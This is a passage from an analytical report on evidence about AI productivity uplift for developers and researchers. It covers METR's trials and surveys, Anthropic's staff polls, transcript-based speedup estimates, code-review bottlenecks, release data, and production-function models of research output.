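METR says its estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI sped up these developers, because the data leave out the most enthusiastic AI users and the tasks where developers expected AI to help most. METR thinks these users and tasks are a minority, which would limit the error, but the most active AI users may be the people METR would most like to know about.

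This argument depends on AI helping most with the tasks where developers expect it to help most. That is not obvious, because developers badly misjudged AI in the first trial. The best support for it is that the slowdown in that trial disappeared on the tasks where they had predicted the largest savings, so their relative judgments were fairly good. The argument also only concerns time. Some developers said the quality of their finished work, including the amount of testing and documentation, differed depending on whether they had used AI. If they did less testing and documentation with AI, some of the measured saving came from doing less work.

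METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. The full post is more cautious. It concludes, partly from what participants said in conversation, that developers are probably faster with AI than they were in early 2025, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much faster.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026), an independent analyst, used METR's published data to look for larger effects among some tasks and people. TFD estimated that tasks across the whole sample took 6% less time with AI, a speedup of 1.06x. The estimated time saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. That fits METR's argument, though TFD tried several cut-offs and chose one that made the difference large.

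TFD estimated a separate effect for each developer, using a model that pulls the estimates towards the average so that a few unusual tasks don't produce an extreme one. The largest estimate was a 25% time saving, or a 1.33x speedup. TFD gives no margins of error, and the highest of dozens of estimates is probably partly due to luck.

TFD then makes a deliberately generous guess at the effect of selection. It assumes that half the tasks and half the developers are missing, and that their time savings are near the top of what the trial observed. This gives a 20% time saving, or a 1.25x speedup. TFD stresses that this is not a best estimate and can't correct for the missing data.

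The true figure could still be much higher, because the missing tasks may be unlike those in the data. One developer admitted to avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. Suppose such tasks would make up half of all hours if developers did everything by hand, and AI saves 90% of the time on them and 6% on the rest. The total saving would then be 48%, a speedup of 1.9x. But the 2 and 20 hours are one developer's guesses, and the first trial is a good reason to distrust such guesses. Some of the missing tasks may also be Cadillac tasks, where time saved overstates the value gained. The data can't show which of these possibilities is closer to the truth.

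### New designs

METR listed six approaches it might use next. It could run shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps for higher pay, so that people accept working without AI. It could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole trial. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them would probably refuse to join, and the results would be less precise. A third option is to give everyone the same task, which would remove the choice of tasks but also much of the realism that distinguished the first trial.

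The remaining three approaches don't need a group working without AI. METR could study records of how people use AI, design better questionnaires, or test what agents can do by themselves. METR has since also examined Anthropic's internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published in November, piloted the fixed-task approach. Every participant had eight hours to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further). METR randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Because everyone had AI, nobody had a reason to refuse. METR counted only the hours a person spent actively working, so time that an agent spent running alone did not distort the measurement.

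People using Fable 5 achieved in about 4.4 hours what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. METR published this as a research note, which goes through less review than its full reports. The figure compares two models, so it does not measure the speedup over working without AI. That speedup would be 1.8x if Opus 4.6 was no help on this task, and about 2.7x if Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as working by hand. The pilot had no group working by hand, so it cannot show which is right. Like the earlier set exercises, its task has a clear measure of success, which many research questions lack.

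## What workers report and what their AI transcripts suggest

Surveys avoid the problem that undermined METR's second trial, because respondents don't have to work without AI. They are also cheap enough to cover hundreds of people. But respondents have to imagine how the past month would have gone without AI, and the developers in METR's first trial got an easier version of that question badly wrong.

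### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had programmed for 12 years, programmed with AI for 19 months and used coding agents for 7 months. Half regularly used Claude Code. METR found them mainly through GitHub, academic directories, X and its own staff's contacts, and paid about 70% of them an average of $200. The response rate was 2% among people METR emailed and much higher among its staff and their contacts.

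METR asked about value in three ways:

- how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of themselves, identical except for having no AI, their team would need to replace them
- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI

The median answers implied that AI increased the value of workers' output by 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question. When METR asked how much faster AI made workers' tasks, the median answer was 3x. The researcher with the dashboards would have answered similarly, with 1.4x for value and 3x for speed. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figure, and was surprised that the gap was not larger.

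The differences among the value questions are harder to explain. Someone who would have needed two months to match last month's work should also say she would have produced half as much in one month, but answers to those two questions differed noticeably. METR also expected people to name larger numbers of copies, because copies have to divide the work and coordinate, but did not clearly find this. Some respondents may have had only a general impression of how much AI helped and turned it into a rough number each time.

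METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median answer was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027, so respondents expected slower growth in the coming year than they remembered from the last. METR notes that 1.3x is close to the speedup that developers in its first trial believed AI gave them at the time. AI had in fact slowed those developers down, so the match doesn't show that 1.3x was accurate. It may still have been right for the survey's respondents, who do more varied work.

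### Checks on the answers

METR gave each response points for signs of carelessness or confusion, such as claiming longer experience with AI agents than with language models in general. It removed 10 of the 359 responses because they had more than five points. Only about a third had no points, and the most common fault was reporting shares of working time that added up to far more than 100%. The choice of cut-off does not affect most of the main results, but it can change the median for speed.

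The value answers were moderately correlated with one another. These checks can catch careless answers but not sincere mistakes. Someone who wrongly believed that AI had doubled the value of her work would pass them by answering two months, two copies and one half.

METR therefore looked more closely at seven people who had claimed a value uplift of at least 10x on two or more questions. It could see published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions did not match what it thought agents could do. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this had increased the speed or quantity of the work more than its value. It knew too little about the last two to judge.

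METR could not confirm any of the tenfold claims. But these seven people are only 2% of the sample, and the medians would be the same if all of them had answered 3x. The review is better evidence about extreme answers than about the typical answer of 2x.

METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates. They knew about the earlier overestimate, which may have made their estimates more accurate or led them to correct too far. They may also do different work, or have fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that knowing about the overestimate made its staff more accurate.

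As another check, METR asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was equivalent to 29% of salary. This is consistent with a large perceived benefit, but METR considers it weak evidence. It had a language model guess salaries from people's employers and locations, and some answers apparently exceeded the respondent's entire wage. Employees' answers may also leave out most of the tools' value, because much of the benefit goes to their employers.

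### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a 20% gain in productivity.

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked respondents to choose from bands such as "40-60% more done in the same time", so the 50% gain means 1.5x as much output per hour. The survey offered six bands for getting more done but only one for getting less done. The top band covered every gain above 100%, and 14% of respondents chose it, so the average depends on the number Anthropic assigned to that band. Counting those respondents as 300% more productive instead of 110% would raise the average by about 27 percentage points.

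The questionnaire also asked for people's names. Anthropic acknowledges that respondents may have exaggerated the benefits of their employer's product, and that people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to take part. About half of the respondents answered posts on the company's Slack channels. The rest were among 207 people the researchers contacted directly, 31% of whom replied.

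Respondents estimated that nobody would have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. Their examples included data dashboards, documentation, and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. If Claude was involved in 59% of all work, these extra tasks made up about 16% of it. If they were worth nothing, output of 1.5x would fall to 1.26x, or to about 1.4x if they were worth half as much as other work. These estimates depend on both percentages being shares of output, which is unclear from the questionnaire. If they are, the extra tasks account for at most about half of the reported gain.

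More than half of the respondents said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work to Claude, and many described checking its output closely. This resembles how people would work in a tool period. However, they mostly used Claude Code, which by then typically took about 20 actions in a row without human input, so the 1.5x partly reflects using an agent.

The reported gain was much larger seven months later. *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4x as much output with it as without any AI, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless".

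The model's system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and risks, is much vaguer. In it, Anthropic reported a "productivity uplift" relative to no AI assistance, with a wide spread and a geometric mean "on the order of 4×". The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so the geometric mean of 2x and 8x is 4x. The system card doesn't include the question or the number of respondents, but METR says its source was a Slack poll of 130 people, presumably the same one.

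The fuller wording matters because it excludes entirely new kinds of project, and with them some of the Cadillac tasks. But it still refers to output rather than value, so a researcher could count dashboards and extra plots that she added to a project she would have done anyway. Anthropic expects that the true uplift was "somewhat lower", because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and because developers in METR's research had overestimated their gains.

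Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay by Ryan Greenblatt, is more sceptical. Greenblatt thinks serial uplift, which covers meetings and thinking as well as coding, is very unlikely to be 4x. He guesses it is about 1.55x overall and 1.75x for research engineering, though he has little confidence in either number. He also thinks well-informed Anthropic employees who have thought about it in some detail would put serial uplift closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

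Greenblatt's estimate and the poll may both be roughly right if they measure different things. Suppose Mythos Preview made researchers 4x faster at hands-on project work, which took up half their week, and didn't speed up the other half. By Amdahl's law, they would do the whole week's work 1.6x faster. Greenblatt doesn't derive his guess this way, and nobody has published how the poll's respondents treated meetings and thinking time.

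Anthropic's experience with more specific claims also gives some reason to adjust workers' reports downward. In the first weeks of internal use, people credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. When Anthropic followed up, it found these contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic checked only positive claims, so it could not have found cases where people underestimated the model. In a separate survey of 18 staff, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. That is compatible with a large uplift, since a tool can speed up many tasks without being able to do a whole job.

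| Survey | Respondents | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Work done in the same time | 1.5x (mean) |
| METR, early 2026 | 349 technical workers | Value of work | 1.4x to 2x (medians) |
| METR, early 2026 | The same people | Speed on tasks | 3x (median) |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 130 people in research teams | Output on usual kinds of project | About 4x (median) |

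Each row reports answers to a different question, and the 2026 surveys also covered different groups. The rise from 1.5x to 4x at Anthropic therefore can't be read as a measured increase, even though its models improved greatly in between.

### Estimating speedup from transcripts

A transcript records what someone asked an AI system to do and when, so the time spent with AI can be taken from it instead of guessed. The time the same work would have taken without AI still has to be estimated. In an earlier study of 100,000 conversations, Anthropic had Claude estimate both times. Amy Deng of METR also calculated speedup as the ratio of the two times, but she took the time with AI from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff had produced in January 2026.

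Her method has four steps:

1. One language model shortens each transcript by summarising what the agent did, while keeping the changes it made to the code.
2. A second model acts as a judge. It identifies which requests succeeded and estimates how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same results by hand. Failed or abandoned requests count as zero, and so does work on setting up agents.
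3. Deng splits each day into ten-minute windows and counts those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counts once, however many agents the person was using.
4. For each person and day, she divides the judge's total by the time from step 3.

If someone typed messages in twelve ten-minute windows and the judge estimated that the work would take eight hours unaided, the speedup would be eight hours divided by two, or 4x. Time when an agent runs alone does not count, which is reasonable if the person is doing something else. But if the person spends half an hour reading a long code change without typing, several windows of work may also go uncounted, which makes the speedup look too large. A single short message counts as ten full minutes, which has the opposite effect.

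Allowing for variation between days, Deng estimated speedups from about 1.5x to about 13x. The best estimates for the seven people were:

| Person | Average number of main agents running | Hours a day with Claude Code | Speedup on those tasks | Implied hours of unaided work a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.3 | 11.6x | 132 |
| B | 1.52 | 4.1 | 6.3x | 26 |
| C | 1.40 | 3.9 | 5.1x | 20 |
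| D | 1.17 | 2.0 | 3.9x | 8 |
| E | 1.19 | 3.0 | 3.3x | 10 |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.2x | 10 |
| G | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.1x | 3 |

The last column multiplies the two before it and is only approximate, but it helps show what the speedups mean. Without AI, person A could not have done 132 hours of work in a day and would not have tried, so the 11.6x compares his actual day with an impossible one.

Deng calls her figures a soft upper bound on each person's true uplift, partly because they include Cadillac tasks, which people would not have done without AI. For one staff member, she had human estimates for eight pull requests. The equivalent of three and a half of these were Cadillac tasks, and they made up about 47% of that person's estimated unaided time. Person A's most extreme transcript had a speedup of 196x. He typed two messages asking an agent to assess 23 software tools against a specification,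 which the judge estimated would take 785 minutes unaided. Someone working by hand might well have looked at only three or four tools and picked one.

The judge's time estimates also tend to be too high. When Deng compared them with 34 human estimates, they were typically within a factor of two to three, and in most cases higher. The two sets had a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, which is high but shows only that they agree, since the humans were guessing too. The judge counts a session as a success when the user leaves without complaining, and it misses cases where a later session undoes the work of an earlier one. Its estimates are also for a general software engineer, while METR's staff specialise and would often have been faster.

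When Deng asked several staff how much faster Claude Code had made their day's tasks, every answer was below the method's best estimate for that person, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. If workers tend to overstate their gains, the method overstates them even more.

The transcripts also omit the rest of the workday. Deng describes a researcher who spends four hours coding with a 4x speedup and four hours in meetings. The same work would have taken her 20 hours without AI, so her overall speedup is 2.5x. Even this lower figure measures uplift on the new tasks rather than the gain in value.

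The bound is soft because the data cover only Claude Code. Someone who gained even more from AI on other work could exceed it, although Deng thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

People who ran more agents at once generally had larger speedups, though with only seven people the pattern could have other causes. Person A often had more than ten terminal sessions open and sometimes left agents to work alone for one to three hours. All seven figures measure work with a coding agent, so none applies directly to a tool period, and person A's is probably the least relevant.

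### Epoch's study of Codex contributors

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, adapted Deng's method to public code. It studied 41 core contributors to the repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. Epoch had three language models estimate how long one experienced engineer would have needed to make each pull request by hand, and took the median. It divided those hours evenly among the days when the contributor saved changes for that pull request, then added up each contributor's daily hours.

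Epoch did not know how long anyone had worked, so it could not calculate a speedup. Instead, it looked for days when someone's work would have taken an estimated 24-plus hours without AI.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | Share at 24 hours or more (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 2.0% (0.7% to 5.8%) |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 0.7% (0.3% to 1.8%) |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 1.0% (0.5% to 2.0%) |
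| Q1 2026 | 913 | 5.1% (4.1% to 6.5%) |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 8.2% (6.8% to 9.9%) |

Epoch's headline comparison is 8% in the second quarter of 2026 against 2% a year earlier. The 2% is a poor baseline because it represents just two days. The share was about 1% in the rest of 2025 and rose sharply in early 2026, which is better evidence of a change. But the intervals are too narrow, because Epoch treated every day as independent even though the same 41 people contributed many of them.

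These estimates are also an upper bound on the time saved, mainly because engineers without AI would have built less or built differently. If an agent writes 500 lines of tests where a person would have written 50, the judges estimate the time for all 500. The estimated trend could be too steep for the same reason, if agents' code became longer or more elaborate during the year.

The 24-hour threshold also adds uncertainty. The three models largely agreed on which pull requests were bigger, but for the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the estimates are double the true figure, a day counted as 24 hours of work was really 12, which a person could have worked without AI. Epoch also inferred working days from when people saved their changes, so an engineer who worked for four days and saved everything on the last would appear to have done it all in one. Neither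 problem would produce a rise unless it got worse over time, but both make it hard to say how much time AI saved on any given day.

### How far to discount self-reports

Developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their time by 39 percentage points. The simplest correction would be to add 39 points to the time people claim to need with AI. A claimed speedup of 2x would then mean taking 89% of the unaided time instead of 50%, which is a speedup of only about 1.1x.

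But expressed as a ratio, the same error is an overestimate of the speedup by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing 2x by that factor gives about 1.3x.

| Claimed speedup | Corrected by 39 points | Corrected by a factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 0.9x | 0.9x |
| 2x | 1.1x | 1.3x |
| 3x | 1.4x | 2.0x |
| 4x | 1.6x | 2.7x |

The two corrections give similar results for small claims and very different ones for large claims, and we can't tell from the trial which is right. The first also implies, absurdly, that no corrected speedup can exceed 2.6x. Even if AI did a task instantly and the worker said so, the corrected time would be 39% of the unaided time.

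There are better reasons not to apply either correction to the 2026 surveys. Developers in the trial estimated the time saved on tasks they had listed in advance, while respondents to METR's survey mainly estimated the value of a month's work. The trial also covered only large, old projects and early-2025 models, and the survey's respondents had more practice with coding agents. When AI makes only a small difference, people can easily be wrong about whether it helps or hurts. Someone who finishes a day's work in an hour may misjudge the size of the gain but is unlikely to have been slowed down.

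Anthropic makes a related argument that its employees' gains might reflect skill in deciding what to delegate. METR had linked the slowdown to large codebases and unwritten knowledge, and Anthropic's employees said they tended not to give Claude tasks of that kind. This explanation is plausible, but METR's developers were also free to work on any issue without AI, and on average they still chose badly about when to use it.

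Experience could also make self-reports less accurate. To estimate a speedup, people need a sense of how long work takes by hand, and heavy users of agents are losing that sense. Anthropic quotes one employee who had not personally written any code for about five months. The developers in METR's trial still did half of their issues without AI, and even with this recent experience of working both ways, they misjudged how AI affected their speed.

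Surveys usually give larger gains than trials, but this doesn't settle how much to discount self-reported gains, because most of the relevant trials took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, when the tools were much better. METR knows of only one study that measured both perceived and actual gains for the same people on the same measure, its own first trial. Trials may also miss part of the gain, as Deng notes of people who run several agents at once.

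Some discount on the self-reported figures is still justified. METR could not confirm any of the largest claims in its survey, Anthropic expects its own 4x to be too high, and keen users of AI are probably more likely to answer such surveys. METR still finds it plausible that the true averages are close to those in its survey. A value uplift of 2x in March 2026 is possible for people like its respondents, but it is safer to treat that as a high estimate than a central one. The evidence does not support replacing it with 1.1x or any other exact figure.

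Better evidence would require checking people's answers against something their own beliefs can't influence. METR suggests asking respondents what they would accept in return for giving up their AI tools for a month, then actually taking the tools away from some of them. It also recommends asking managers about the people they supervise, and surveying the same workers again to see whether their forecasts match what they later report. Deng proposes testing the transcript method against a randomized trial. If developers in the trial also estimated their own speedups, researchers could compare the measured speedup with both the judge's estimate and the developers' estimates for the same work.

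## How much finished work the extra code yields

A software team's records show who wrote each code change, who reviewed it and whether it became part of the product. Unlike survey answers, they don't depend on guesswork. Records published in 2026 show that people who use AI write much more code, but the increase shrinks at each stage between writing code and delivering something people use.

### A company that told its engineers to double their output

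*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by how many pull requests each engineer merged into the shared code per month. The company paid for commercial AI tools and did not limit their use.

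The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase also includes the effect of other changes at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. In their main estimate, AI had multiplied developers' output by 1.46 by April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use.

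Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so this was not a randomized trial. Productive developers accumulate AI-written code faster, which can make heavy use look more helpful than it is. A less strict version of the model gives 1.72x. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted the tools give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues consider these estimates too low because the methods treat the company-wide growth of early 2026 as a general time trend, even if AI caused it.

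A public target also gives people a reason to inflate the count, for instance by splitting one change into several. The records show little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Developers were active for about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes rose faster than pull requests overall (2.6x against 1.8x), but without the company's issue tracker the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. They acknowledge that none of these checks measures what the added code accomplished.

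Senior engineers gained about as much as junior ones, unlike in Microsoft's earlier Copilot trial, where the estimates for senior developers were much lower. The age of the code mattered more. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, although the newer repositories also used more modern programming languages and tools. This fits METR's finding that AI slowed people working on ten-year-old projects.

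### Review as the bottleneck

The extra code has to be checked, but as the company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote something fell from about 39% to 21%. Combined with the rise in output, this means each developer produced 2.09 times as many pull requests but only about 1.1 times as many with a written human comment. Almost all the growth was therefore in pull requests that people either approved silently or did not review. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, so the 1.1 figure may understate how much checking took place.

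It is unclear whether quality suffered. He et al. describe the share of pull requests that the company merged as essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%. That share is a weak test of quality because a more lenient review process would merge more bad code. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers were more likely to open a bug fix within a week, but also more likely to open a new feature, by almost the same margin. These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they would not reveal faults that take months to appear.

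Code that works today may also be harder to change later. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a controlled experiment in which developers built on code that other people had written with AI assistance. He and colleagues report that the experiment found no loss of maintainability, but they also cite observational studies in which AI-written code added complexity and its owners understood it less well. The controlled experiment better isolates the effect of AI, while the observational studies are closer to what happens when a large project adds such code for months.

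Review also became slower. The slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human review took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 hours at its peak and about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall turnaround recovered mainly because more changes skipped this kind of review. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only by a factor of about 1.7, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

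Public repositories show a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. A human other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and this share stayed roughly level from early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, so it may come from a few very prolific people. Among "fleet operators", a label that suggests people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

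In open-source projects more broadly, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a human and an AI together were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for changes made without AI. This is worrying because newcomers are the least likely to notice when AI-generated code breaks an unwritten rule of the project.

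Anthropic also reports that human review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. When the company tested it on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

### From lines of code to released software

A merged pull request is only part of a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the increase reaches releases, the packaged versions of programs that users install. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting software projects, and separated three generations of tools. The first is autocomplete, as in the original Copilot. "Sync agents" edit files and run code while the developer watches and approves their changes. "Async agents" take a whole task, work on it alone and return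 a pull request.

They matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. Developers from the same year would have made a less reliable comparison, because some were probably using AI without leaving a public trace. The table gives output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to what it would have been without the tool.

| Measure of output | Autocomplete | Sync agents | All three generations |
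|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 3.3x | 8.4x | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 1.5x | 2.9x | 3.9x |
| Commits | 1.4x | 2.1x | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 1.1x | 1.7x | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.1x | 1.3x | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.3x |

The last column adds together gains from different groups of people. The autocomplete users adopted Copilot in 2022 and the others adopted agents in 2025, so no single group was measured making the 2.8x gain in commits. The figures also average each developer's percentage change, so small contributors count as much as large ones. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. This weighting raises the averages because occasional contributors gained most. Sync agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62%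 in the most active quarter. The 62% figure is probably a better guide to full-time professionals.

Sync agents are closer to how people would use AI in a tool period than async agents are, although the boundary is blurred because Claude Code can work either way. Without async agents, the combined figure falls from 2.8x to about 2.4x for commits and from 2.5x to about 1.8x for pull requests. It stays at 1.3x for releases because Demirer and colleagues did not attribute any releases to async agents.

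Releases are an imperfect measure of finished work. A project that publishes a new version every month may put twice as many improvements into each one, which the count would miss. The effect on releases also built up gradually after adoption, so some of the extra code may not have shipped within 30 weeks. The effect also varied widely between tools. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but by almost nothing among those who adopted GitHub's sync agent or OpenAI's Codex. The 1.3x figure could therefore be too low, but the true increase in finished work would have to be much larger to match the rise in lines of code.

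### A model of the lost gain

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as reviewing and testing. If output at one stage grows by a factor *G* while the human work at the next stage stays fixed, output at the next stage grows by

[θ*G*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly a stage's output depends on its input from the previous stage, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between that input and human work. They chose θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, the values that best fit the autocomplete results. An elasticity this far below 1 means extra code can do little to replace the human work of turning it into a product.

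With these values, the 3.3x rise in lines of code from autocomplete becomes 1.55x for files and, after four more stages, 1.09x for releases. The measured values were 1.51x and 1.10x. By the same formula, a tool that produced unlimited lines of code without helping at any later stage would still raise releases by only about 9%. In this model, autocomplete had already produced nearly all the increase in releases that faster typing could, and any substantial further increase had to come from help with the later stages.

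Sync agents appear to provide some of that help. When the researchers fed the agents' rise in lines of code into the autocomplete model, it predicted much smaller gains in files, commits and pull requests than people achieved. If future tools take over more of the testing and integration, the gap between code and releases may narrow.

The elasticity of 0.25 is a rough estimate. The model fits two adjustable numbers to only five later stages and assumes both are the same at every stage. It also holds human effort fixed, although developers who save time writing code can spend it on reviewing and testing. The researchers call the model highly stylised and treat the result as suggestive.

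### Software that nobody uses

Even a finished program may add little if nobody wants it. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in several online stores. Monthly releases in Apple's App Store ranged from 30,000 to 50,000 between 2023 and early 2025, then reached about 100,000 by April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. Releases in Google's Play Store recovered modestly after a long decline.

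The number of new apps rose, but their total use did not. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling in all three stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

They conclude that the new apps did not help people find software better suited to their needs, but the evidence for this is weaker. If the number of apps doubles while the share that reaches ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number that reaches ten ratings still rises by a third. New apps also compete for users' limited time, and people may take longer than three months to discover a good one. The data do show that counting new apps would greatly overstate how much more software people were using.

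A team that writes code for its own research doesn't need to attract customers, so part of this loss may not apply to it. It can still produce more analyses than anyone has time to read. Anthropic says its staff, working with capable models, have produced far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

### What Anthropic's code counts measure

AI companies often cite the share of their code that AI writes as a sign of progress. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure includes only lines that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracing has gaps and the remaining lines include files generated by other software. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

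The share of code written by AI is a very weak measure of productivity. If an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and now writes 20 while Claude writes 80, Claude's share is 80% but she produces no more code than before. We need the total amount of code to tell whether output has grown.

Anthropic reports in an essay that its engineers merged 8 times as many lines of code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere the essay gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, but 2024 makes more sense because the essay also says that output was constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. The company warns that 8x is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

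If Claude wrote 80% of a total that is 8 times as large as before, the other 20% is 1.6 times as much code as engineers used to merge altogether. Yet Anthropic says that much of its code now comes from Claude, with engineers directing and reviewing. Engineers are unlikely to be typing more than they did before Claude, so much of that 20% probably also came from Claude or from other automatic tools. This supports Anthropic's claim that 80% is an underestimate, but it also means that a line of merged code need not represent any human effort.

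Some of the additional work was clearly worth doing. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Without AI, the company would probably have left those errors alone, so the four-year estimate is a poor measure of the fixes' value.

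### From eight times the code to research output

Kwa tried to work out what the 8x figure implies for researcher uplift. His starting point is a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which research output is

*Y* = *C*^β × *N*^(1 − β).

*C* is the amount of code a researcher produces, *N* is the amount of everything else, such as thinking and writing, and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. He sets β at one half, roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable, and assumes that AI helps only with code.

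Under this formula, a researcher gets the most done by continuing to spend half her time on code, however fast coding becomes. Her other work then stays the same while her code output rises by a factor of *M*, so her research output rises by a factor of *U* = *M*^β. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, *U* is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

Cobb-Douglas assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between code and other work. Kwa also tried a more general formula that allows any elasticity σ. If AI makes each hour of coding *g* times as productive, and researchers divide their time as well as possible, then

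*U* = [β*g*^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1)) and *M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ − 1).

Nobody outside Anthropic knows *g*, but *M* is 8, so each value of σ implies a value for *g* and one for *U*.

| Elasticity σ | Implied speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8.0x | 50% | 2.83x |
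| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

Researcher uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for thinking, because two effects nearly cancel out. If code is a poor substitute, extra code is worth less, which lowers the uplift. But researchers would then have moved most of their time from coding to thinking, so they could have produced 8 times the code only if AI had made coding extremely fast. The many extra hours of thinking raise the uplift again.

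The cancellation depends on *M* being close to 8. For elasticities near 1, Kwa shows that

ln *U* ≈ β ln *M* + β(1 − β)[(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*](σ − 1).

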